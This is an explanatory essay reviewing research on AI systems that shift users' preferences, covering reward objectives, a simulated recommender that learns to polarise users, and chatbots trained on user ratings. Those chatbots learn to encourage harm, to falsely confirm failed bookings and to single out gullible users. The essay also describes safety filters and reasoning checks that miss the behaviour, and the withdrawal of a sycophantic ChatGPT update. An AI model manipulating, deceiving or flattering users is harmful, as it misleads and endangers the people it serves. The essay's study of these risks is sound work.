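The choice of objective can reverse the direction in which a system pushes a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a game in which a robot and a person make soup by carrying onions to a pot and plates of soup to a counter. The person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who likes carrying onions gets more enjoyment from making the same soup. If the person starts out liking only the plate job, a robot that maximises real-time reward could block the plates until the person gives in and starts carrying onions. A robot that maximises initial reward would instead keep the person away from the onions, even when carrying one would help with the soup.

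### Lock-in across a population

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a gentler form of lock-in among people who each have a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of its user's values $V$. At every step it closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap, so when $\lambda$ is low, the estimate adjusts slowly to changes in the user's values. The user's values move towards the assistant's estimate with strength $\alpha$, and towards $E$, the values that suit current circumstances, with strength $w$. Friends and random exploration also change them.

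If one leaves out friends and randomness and lets circumstances drift at a steady speed $v$, the equations imply that the user ends up a constant distance behind:

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

For example, an assistant whose pull on its user is twice its learning rate triples the distance. People in the model have no reason to stop using such an assistant, because their use depends on how well it matches their values, and it can match them closely while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed strength of alignment can stop people adapting to change, and they favour assistants that adapt more. Their results follow from the assumption that a well-aligned assistant pulls its user towards the user's past values, and the model cannot show that real assistants do this.

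### The reluctant poet

The initial reward can give a system a reason to change a user, even though the user's changed preferences never enter the score. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

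Under Derek's initial preferences, the best outcome is that he becomes a poet and stays one. An assistant that maximises initial reward therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though this makes him hate it and score every further step at −10. The change in Derek is a side effect of giving him what he asked for. His later scores could be arbitrarily low without any change to his initial preferences, so maximising initial reward can lead to outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by the real-time measure.

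Real-time reward works better for Derek. A system maximising it leaves him alone, because turning him into a miserable poet would bring no reward. But the same objective leads the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so a designer cannot just adopt whichever objective did well in the last example. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ParetoUD, which allows only changes that no version of the person would reject. They find that each objective either permits undesirable influence or rules out too much.

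### A theorem about long horizons

Bob's case depends on the numbers in it, but the reasoning applies more widely. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for DR-MDPs with two cognitive states, an original one $\theta_0$ and a changed one $\theta_1$. Actions have certain results, the system can bring about $\theta_1$ only by a particular influencing action, and the change is permanent. Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run, starting from situation $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Suppose some policy $\pi$ satisfies

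$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_1) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

for a positive number $\epsilon$, where $s'$ is the situation just after the influencing action and $\Pi_0$ contains the policies that never take that action. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at any sufficiently long horizon.

If the changed person is easier to satisfy in the long run, a system that looks far enough ahead will change them. In the proof, the system gives up a fixed amount of reward during the steps it takes to reach the point of influence. After that, it receives on average over $\epsilon$ more reward per step than any policy that leaves the person alone. As the horizon grows, the total gain eventually exceeds the initial loss.

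The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he can return to his natural state, but the same arithmetic applies. Compared with doing nothing, influencing Bob yields 110 less reward in the first step and 90 more in each later one. Influencing him gives a higher total reward once $90(H-1)$ exceeds 110, which happens at the third step.

The theorem's condition can fail, as it does for Derek, because poetry makes him harder to satisfy. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the horizon may have to be, and it does not show whether the change is bad.

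### Why a short horizon is not a full solution

Since influencing the user can increase reward over long horizons, one response is to make systems myopic. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps in some ways and hurts in others. They construct a case in which doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Changing the person takes two steps, each with a reward of −10. The following steps give rewards of 9, then 8, then 7 and so on, until the rewards turn negative.

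| Horizon | Total from influencing | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change the person, because the change takes two steps. More generally, a short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. With a horizon of two to five steps, the system could change the person but wouldn't have enough time to make up the reward it loses by doing so. From six to fifteen steps, influencing the person is the better policy. From sixteen steps on, the horizon includes enough of the later losses that leaving the person alone is better again.

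A system with a short horizon can thus miss the long-term drawbacks of influence as well as its benefits. Clickbait is the standard example. A misleading headline gets more clicks today than an honest one, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations and less likely to click tomorrow. A recommender with a horizon of one optimises only for the immediate click, so it chooses clickbait. This reduces the reader's trust, although the system gains nothing from that loss. A recommender with a longer horizon would choose ordinary news.

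YouTube began exploring longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. They warn that a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to addict its users, which takes many steps and would increase reward only later. No single horizon is therefore safe against both clickbait and addiction.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session, which depends partly on the videos it shows later. Each time the company retrains the predictor on sessions from its latest version, the predictions come to reflect what that version shows next, and the recommender shifts towards videos that lead to longer sessions. This happens even though the recommender looks myopic, since it makes one choice at a time and does no planning.

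Carroll and colleagues point out that repeating this cycle amounts to a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate and users' habits are stable, the procedure converges on the policy a long-horizon planner would find. They therefore suggest judging a recommender's horizon by the longest-term quantity it predicts. In practice, the predictions are noisy, audiences change, and platforms reorder results for variety, all of which may weaken the effect.

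### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

The arguments so far concern which policies are optimal. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simulated recommender of political articles to test whether a learning algorithm would find such a policy by itself. They call the behaviour user tampering.

The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Each user has a probability of clicking on an article from each source. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others, and a "centrist" starts at 0.4 for centrist articles and 0.2 for each of the others. There are also a moderate left-wing user and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones. The recommender is given only the number of articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the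 user has clicked, not the probabilities themselves.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then added one way for articles to change users. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the probability that they will click on left-wing articles tends to rise, up to a limit of 0.75. The same holds in reverse for right-wing users, but centrists do not react this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on studies in which exposure to opposing views made social media users more polarised, though they stress that their version is greatly simplified.

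They trained the recommender by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will lead to in each situation and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Then they ran 10,000 trials with each user. With left-wing users, the trained recommender usually went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed what kind of user it was dealing with.
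2. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on but which made them more left-wing.
3. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often than they would have at the start.

With right-wing users it did the opposite. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it recommended what the user already liked. The three phases also appeared with four users not used in training, including two with more extreme views. Nobody had programmed the strategy, and the recommender was rewarded only for clicks.

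In the middle phase, the recommender gives up some clicks now to get more later, as the theorem describes. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 of an expected click, because the user clicks left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and right-wing ones with probability 0.1. If the article raises the probability of later left-wing clicks by a tenth, from 0.4 to 0.44, the recommender makes up the loss after showing eight more left-wing articles. That explains why it shows polarising articles early and stops later.

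Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommends ten articles at random and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned about as much reward as the trained recommender. They infer that safer policies of similar value exist and that training repeatedly led away from them. But about a third of the ten random recommendations come from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarises its users to some extent. The result therefore does not show how much reward a recommender would lose by leaving its users' politics unchanged.

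### Whether influence is too hard to learn or too weak to pay

Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into their simulated users, so their experiment shows that a recommender can discover such an effect. It cannot show that the effect exists on a real platform or is large enough to matter there. The forum post on Russell's argument raises a similar doubt.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender chose among three sources, using a simple form of Q-learning that they picked because it provably converges on the best policy. Large platforms use deep neural networks, which have no such guarantee and might settle on a good policy that does not involve changing users. Platforms also choose among vast numbers of items, and their users' interests shift for reasons unrelated to the feed. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that their simulation provides little evidence of how tampering would look on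 such platforms, and they call for tests with deep learning, more complex simulated users and longer series of recommendations.

However, a recommender can learn to persuade users without understanding persuasion. It only has to detect that certain items tend to come before higher rewards, which is easy when the reward soon follows the influence. Clickbait is rewarded at the next click, and a flattering reply is rewarded in the user's rating of that reply. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes manipulation that emerged in a chatbot when the model learned from users' thumbs-up ratings.

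The objection also questions how strong the effect is, and the simulation's arithmetic partly supports it. If a right-wing article raised the strong left user's later clicks by a hundredth instead of a tenth, it would take 75 further left-wing articles to make up for the clicks lost by showing it, and the series has only 30. A weak effect increases total reward only over a long horizon, and the longer the delay, the harder it is for an algorithm to connect the reward with the action that produced it. So the objection is fairly strong against the idea that a feed deliberately moves people's settled convictions over months or years, but much weaker against the idea that it quickly influences moods, habits and passing judgements.

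Strength also depends on the means available. A feed can only select among existing items, whereas a chatbot can write its own arguments for the person it is talking to. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. That is the reverse of what happens to Bob, but it suggests that a conversation can shift even deeply held beliefs.

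In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether recommenders in use had discovered harmful long-term strategies. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a criterion that would help answer it. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect what users want. Researchers can't create that world with real people, but they can simulate it by switching off the effect and retraining the recommender.

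## Evidence from chatbots and from people who used them

Researchers have not yet made that comparison for a chatbot in public use, but they have trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users. They have also measured how real people change after talking to chatbots, some of which were instructed to manipulate them.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot would learn to manipulate people if their ratings were its reward. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, which rated its replies. A training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones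 less likely, and the updated model went into the next round. The algorithm works from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of individual replies, which are usually all a company gets from its users.

| Setting | Situation | What earns good ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user longs to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again | Encouragement |
| Booking assistance | The chatbot's booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | Apparent success |
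| Action advice | The user is undecided about a harmful step, such as starting to smoke | Getting the user to take the step, which they then enjoy |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | Strong agreement |

Before training, the model behaved well except for some bad advice in the action-advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. The trained model told a chef who had once overdosed that a small hit of heroin before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medicine wouldn't make much difference, and it congratulated a couple on a restaurant booking that had failed.

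The chef already wanted heroin, so the chatbot encouraged an existing desire. In the couple's case, it deceived them about a fact. Only the transplant patient was undecided. If the patient skipped the dose and enjoyed the day, later replies earned higher ratings, so the chatbot gained by changing the patient's mind. This is an influence incentive, and the chatbot learned to act on it by leaving out the risks. But the patient was a program, so the experiment cannot show how a real person's wishes would change.

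Few people would approve of a therapist who recommended heroin, so Williams and colleagues also tested therapy conversations with a more realistic mix of users. They had some users, whom they called gameable, reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, and had the rest reward sound advice. The chatbot could see notes from each user's earlier conversations, which hinted at the user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sound advice.

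In one test, two users called Mateo, one independent and one gullible but otherwise identical, admitted to a chatbot that they lost their temper at work and at home. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to help find its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that his wife should be more submissive.

This outcome follows from the objective, because total reward is highest when the chatbot tells each user what that user rewards. In further tests, half the users were gameable, and the chatbot learned to identify them from arbitrary traits, slight differences in their first messages or what they wrote next, though sometimes less accurately. Paid raters are harder to target this way because the model generally has no information about who will judge its replies.

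### Safeguards that led to subtler manipulation

One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. But it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was. The tests were poor at detecting the problem in any case. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

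The other remedy used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the conversations and keep harmful ones out of the training data. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles and one with a five-point harm score. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot did not mention it, agreed that subtitles could be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying tickets. This advice is closer to preference manipulation than a false confirmation is, because it may weaken the user's wish to attend, which a false confirmation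 leaves unchanged.

The GPT-4o-mini filter missed much of the harmful behaviour in the booking and action-advice settings. It detected the behaviour well in the therapy and political settings, but the chatbot still learned to produce blatantly harmful replies there after training only on borderline ones that had passed the filter.

Williams and colleagues also gave the chatbot a private space to reason before replying. Some of that reasoning looked like a plan to manipulate the user, but more often the chatbot argued that the rewarded reply was the right one. Checking the reasoning for stated intent to manipulate would therefore miss much of this behaviour.

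Llama-3-8B is far weaker than today's models, and the simulated users were simpler than people. The 2% result partly addresses the concern about simulated users, since only a small minority of real users would have to rate replies this way. Williams and colleagues expect that more powerful training methods would make the manipulation more effective.

### How a model's own replies can skew the ratings

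A model can distort its own training without changing or deceiving anyone. In RLHF, raters compare the model's own replies, and the comparisons record which reply they preferred but not why. If the model's best replies share an unwanted feature, raters who choose those replies for their quality also reward the feature. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) name this problem in *Alignment Tampering* and demonstrate it with a model they rigged for the purpose.

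Hahm and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", it tended to write either a good reply that mentioned AI or a poor reply that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four replies to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41% of the pairs only the higher-ranked reply mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the lower-ranked reply did. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

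When two replies had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the reply with "AI" 77% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the share of the rigged model's replies that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. Hahm and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of several replies, and this amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation. Existing remedies either left some of the bias in place or made the replies worse.

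The effect disappeared when replies with and without the feature were equally good. Hahm and colleagues built in the link between the feature and reply quality, so they do not show that ordinary training would create it. No rater's preferences changed. But persuasive replies are often good in other ways too, and when they are, raters could unintentionally train a model to persuade.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

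OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which real users' ratings helped to train a product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version the day after that. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

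The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the ratings probably made the problem worse. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes increased sycophancy, though it has no evidence that memory does so in general.

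As in the simulations, the usual checks did not reveal the problem. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

The sycophancy was thus a side effect of training in a deployed system. OpenAI had data on ratings and usage, but neither of its posts reports measuring whether users' preferences changed. The company concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This longer horizon should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward a chatbot for building an attachment that takes weeks to form.

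### What users approve of in real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for harmful influence in its users' conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. A transcript seldom shows what someone would otherwise have believed or valued, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

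The most common kind of severe potential, for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and some had acted on them. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that did not fit their values, such as sending a partner or relative a message written by Claude and then regretting it. The classifiers found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not their own, which is the closest of the three to a change in preferences. This is weak evidence that such changes don't happen, because the method could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned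 it in the same conversation.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, which they often regretted. This suggests that users give harmful conversations lower ratings mainly when they have noticed the harm. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply.

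Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, but Sharma and colleagues found no sign that Anthropic's usual reward signal does so. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over the user's judgement, collected 32 replies to each and used a standard reward model to pick the best. Its choices contained about the same share of harmful replies as the whole set, so it didn't discourage this behaviour either.

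Users may also return to a chatbot that flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence (2025)* reports two experiments, one with hypothetical chats and one with live ones. In both, people who had dealt with a sycophantic model rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Neither experiment measured whether they actually returned.

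### Experiments with chatbots told to manipulate

Transcripts and ratings cannot show how much a chatbot changes people, but experiments can compare people who talked to different chatbots. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of instruction plus a set of psychological tactics. Participants considered imaginary purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after the conversation.

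In the personal conflicts, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the plain manipulative chatbot and in 13% with the helpful one. For purchases, the figures were 61% and 28% in the results section but 62% and 36% in the abstract. Most participants described the manipulative chatbots as helpful. The study measured choices and preferences directly, but only immediately after the conversation. The scenarios were imaginary, so participants probably had no firm preferences beforehand, and weak preferences are the easiest to change.

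A much larger project by Google DeepMind added choices that seemed to have real consequences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal in every conversation. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that argued mostly for one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or staking part of a cash bonus on their investment plan.

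The chatbots had their strongest effect on investment decisions, where both versions changed people's views and their use of the bonus more than the cards did. In the policy experiments, they changed views and persuaded more people to sign petitions, but did not persuade more people to donate money. They were least effective on health. The version told not to deceive strengthened the views people already leaned towards less than the cards did.

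In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version, yet the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Sabour and colleagues also found that psychological tactics did little to increase harmful choices. A developer who counts manipulative phrases may therefore learn little about how strongly a model influences people. The comparison with cards also does not separate manipulation from ordinary argument, since participants might have changed their minds for good reasons.

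Neither experiment tested whether the effects lasted. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, with 53 participants, 47 of whom returned after about two weeks. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement. The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below.

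When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average among the 26 participants who could be included rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed for acts in the control condition, in which participants talked to another chatbot about something unrelated to morality. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

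This is evidence of lasting change, but only in a small group and only in their judgements of the acts they had discussed. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift by chance when people repeat a test. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. They prompted the chatbot to change people's judgements, so the experiment does not show that training would produce such behaviour.

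### Changes that nobody asked the chatbot to make

Ordinary chatbots can also change what people give weight to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. In the second of three rounds, some participants first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value. After each round, participants filled out a questionnaire about their values.

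Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones. The differences were small to medium (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and came mainly from self-enhancement, a group of values that includes achievement and power. They had almost disappeared by the next round, when nobody used AI. This looks more like a passing change in cognitive state than a new set of values. It could still affect training, because people who rate a reply right after reading it may still be in that state.

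Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a change that built up over a month. In two short experiments, they asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After talking for five minutes, 70% of those assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those assigned to a person. The effect also held for people who had originally preferred a human.

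In a trial conducted with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. The share choosing an AI rose from 25% to 32%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82% to 77%.

The change depended on what people talked about. Among people assigned personal topics, the share choosing an AI rose from 32% to 43%, and among those free to discuss anything, it rose from 25% to 34%. The share barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics. Because Shi, Fang and colleagues assigned the topics at random, the passage of time or use of ChatGPT alone can't easily explain the difference.

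It is less clear that people came to want something new. In the short experiments, participants found the AI more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Some may have already wanted such a listener and learned that a chatbot could be one. The trial also relied on what people said they would choose and did not follow them after the 28 days, so it does not show whether they turned to friends less often or whether the change lasted.

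### The missing link to training

No study has shown that training a deployed chatbot causes lasting changes in users' preferences as a side effect. The ChatGPT trial comes closest, because it measured preferences over a month of use and nobody told the model to change them. But it did not test whether training had rewarded the model for behaviour that changes preferences.

People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI at the end of the trial, and OpenAI has found that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. Training on ratings could therefore increase the behaviour that draws people towards the chatbot. But the link between validation and preference is only a correlation. People who were already starting to like the chatbot may have confided more in it and received more validation in return.

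To test whether training a model on users' ratings leads it to change what users want, a company could randomly assign people to a version with that training or one without it, then ask both groups months later what they want. OpenAI ran a randomised comparison before releasing the April 2025 update, but it measured whether people liked and used the new version.

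## Why ordinary training gives no reason to ask first

An AI system that may change what people want could at least ask them beforehand. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, proposed this for recommenders. If a system understood how an item would change a user, it could describe the change and ask before showing the item. They call the user's permission preference-change consent. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a question, for the following reasons:

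1. A system that maximises reward gains from an answer only if some possible answer would change which plan is best for it.
2. Under the usual objectives a refusal seldom does this, because influencing someone who has refused can earn as much as influencing someone who was never asked.
3. Asking has a cost. It takes time, and if the system has to obey a refusal, it loses whatever reward the influence would have brought.
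4. Training strengthens behaviour that raises reward and weakens behaviour that lowers it.

If these premises hold, ordinary training will not teach a system to ask before it influences users, and it will tend to weaken that habit in a system that already has it.

The first premise comes from decision theory, where it concerns the value of information. Let $G$ be the total reward under the training objective, $a$ the system's plan, $y$ the person's answer and $c$ the cost of asking. The expected gain from asking is then:

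$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[G \mid a, y]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[G \mid a] - c$$

The first term is what the system earns on average if it picks its plan after hearing the person's answer, and the second is what it earns on average if it picks without an answer. The first is never smaller, because the system can always ignore the answer. The two are equal when the same plan is best whatever the person says, and in that case asking only lowers what the system earns.

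The second premise is the doubtful one, because whether it is true depends on the objective. We can check it using the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

### Asking Bob first

In the model by Carroll and colleagues, the system can only show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Suppose it could also ask Bob whether he would mind being shown them, an action their paper does not include. Asking takes one step, does not change Bob's state, and scores 0 in either of his two states. Bob starts in his natural state and refuses. The table gives the total reward over ten steps when each step is scored according to Bob's state at that step (real-time reward), his last state (final reward) or his first state (initial reward).

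| Plan | Real-time | Final | Initial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence Bob at once | 800 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Ask, then ignore the refusal | 700 | 900 | −900 |
| Ask, then obey the refusal | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Do nothing and never ask | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Asking is not the best plan under any of the three objectives. Under real-time reward, the question uses up a step that could have earned 100. If Bob refuses, the system still earns 610 more by ignoring him than by obeying him, so his answer doesn't change which action earns the most reward.

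If a developer requires the system to obey any refusal but still lets it influence people it has not asked, the system has a stronger reason not to ask. Asking Bob would then earn it 90 instead of 800. Even if Bob were certain to agree, and scored everything else as before, asking would earn only 700.

Final reward gives the same ranking by a wider margin. Bob is in his natural state when he refuses, but if the system goes ahead, the scores come from the conspiracy theorist he becomes.

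Initial reward makes asking pointless for a different reason. The system leaves Bob alone, as he would wish, because its reward function already contains his original preferences, and his answer would only repeat them. If the question scored 10, like any other step in which nothing happens to Bob, asking and obeying would score the same as doing nothing, and training would favour neither. An assistant with this objective would also have no use for an answer from Derek, the reluctant poet, because his initial preferences already favour the plan that makes him miserable.

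The second premise has an exception, because a person's answer can help a system predict whether influence will work. Suppose that conspiracy theories convert only some people like Bob. The others stay in their natural state and score every conspiracy theory −100. Everyone refuses when asked, but the stubborn people refuse more angrily. A system could test each person by showing them one item, which earns 800 with a person it can convert and −10 with a stubborn one. If it instead asks first and influences only those who refused mildly, it earns 700 with a person it can convert and 90 with a stubborn one. When it can convert between about 2% and 50% of people, asking is the best plan under real-time reward. However, the system uses the question to find out who is susceptible, then influences people who told it not to.

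### What the reward function leaves out

Ordinary training gives an AI system no reason to ask before influencing someone, partly because a standard reward function scores outcomes and has no term for how a preference came to change. Carroll and colleagues' model scores each step according to the person's cognitive state, whether or not the person agreed to enter that state. If two people become conspiracy theorists, one after agreeing to it and the other without being asked, they give identical scores from then on.

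People care about how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin call people's preferences about which processes may alter what they want "preference-change preferences". They observe that people generally approve of self-development, in which someone changes voluntarily by gaining knowledge or experience, and that manipulation lacks the target's permission. Self-development and manipulation could both produce the same new taste.

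Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in their model a person can object to influence only indirectly, by giving low scores to the actions that cause it. They suggest that reward functions could instead score the move from one cognitive state to another. A developer could also score influence differently depending on whether Bob agreed to it or refused. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective can become an ordinary reinforcement learning problem if the whole history is added to the description of the situation, and that history could include Bob's answer. But the developer would have to include his answer deliberately, because a click or a thumbs-up doesn't show whether he agreed to be influenced.

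### The off-switch game

The strongest counterexample is a machine that is unsure what its user wants. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse a robot with a plan whose value to a human is $U$. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know $U$, which could be positive or negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

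Acting at once earns $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, and switching off earns 0. A rational human who knows $U$ allows the plan when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting earns $U$ or 0, whichever is larger. For every possible value of $U$, the larger of $U$ and 0 is at least as large as each of them. The same must then hold on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

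Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting at once yields 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 on average. Waiting yields 7, because the human blocks the plan whenever it would do harm. The robot gains 4.5 by asking, so it would ask even if the question reduced its payoff by 4.

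The robot has this incentive only if it is uncertain about the sign of $U$ and the human decides reasonably well. A robot that already knew the sign would gain nothing from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human's choice were random and unrelated to $U$, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the numerical example, if the human wrongly blocks good plans and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate, the robot does better by asking as long as that rate is below about 39%.

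The robot has a reason to ask because the preferences behind a refusal also determine the score, so a refusal is evidence that the plan would score badly. Under real-time reward, Bob's refusal reflects the preferences he has in his natural state, but most of the score depends on the preferences he has in the state the system puts him in.

### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple example of an assistance game, in which a person and an AI assistant share a goal that only the person knows. Both earn the same reward, so the assistant does better if it finds out the goal. For years researchers could solve such games only when there were very few possible goals.

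Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward. The new algorithm learns to predict the blueprint and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, its assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

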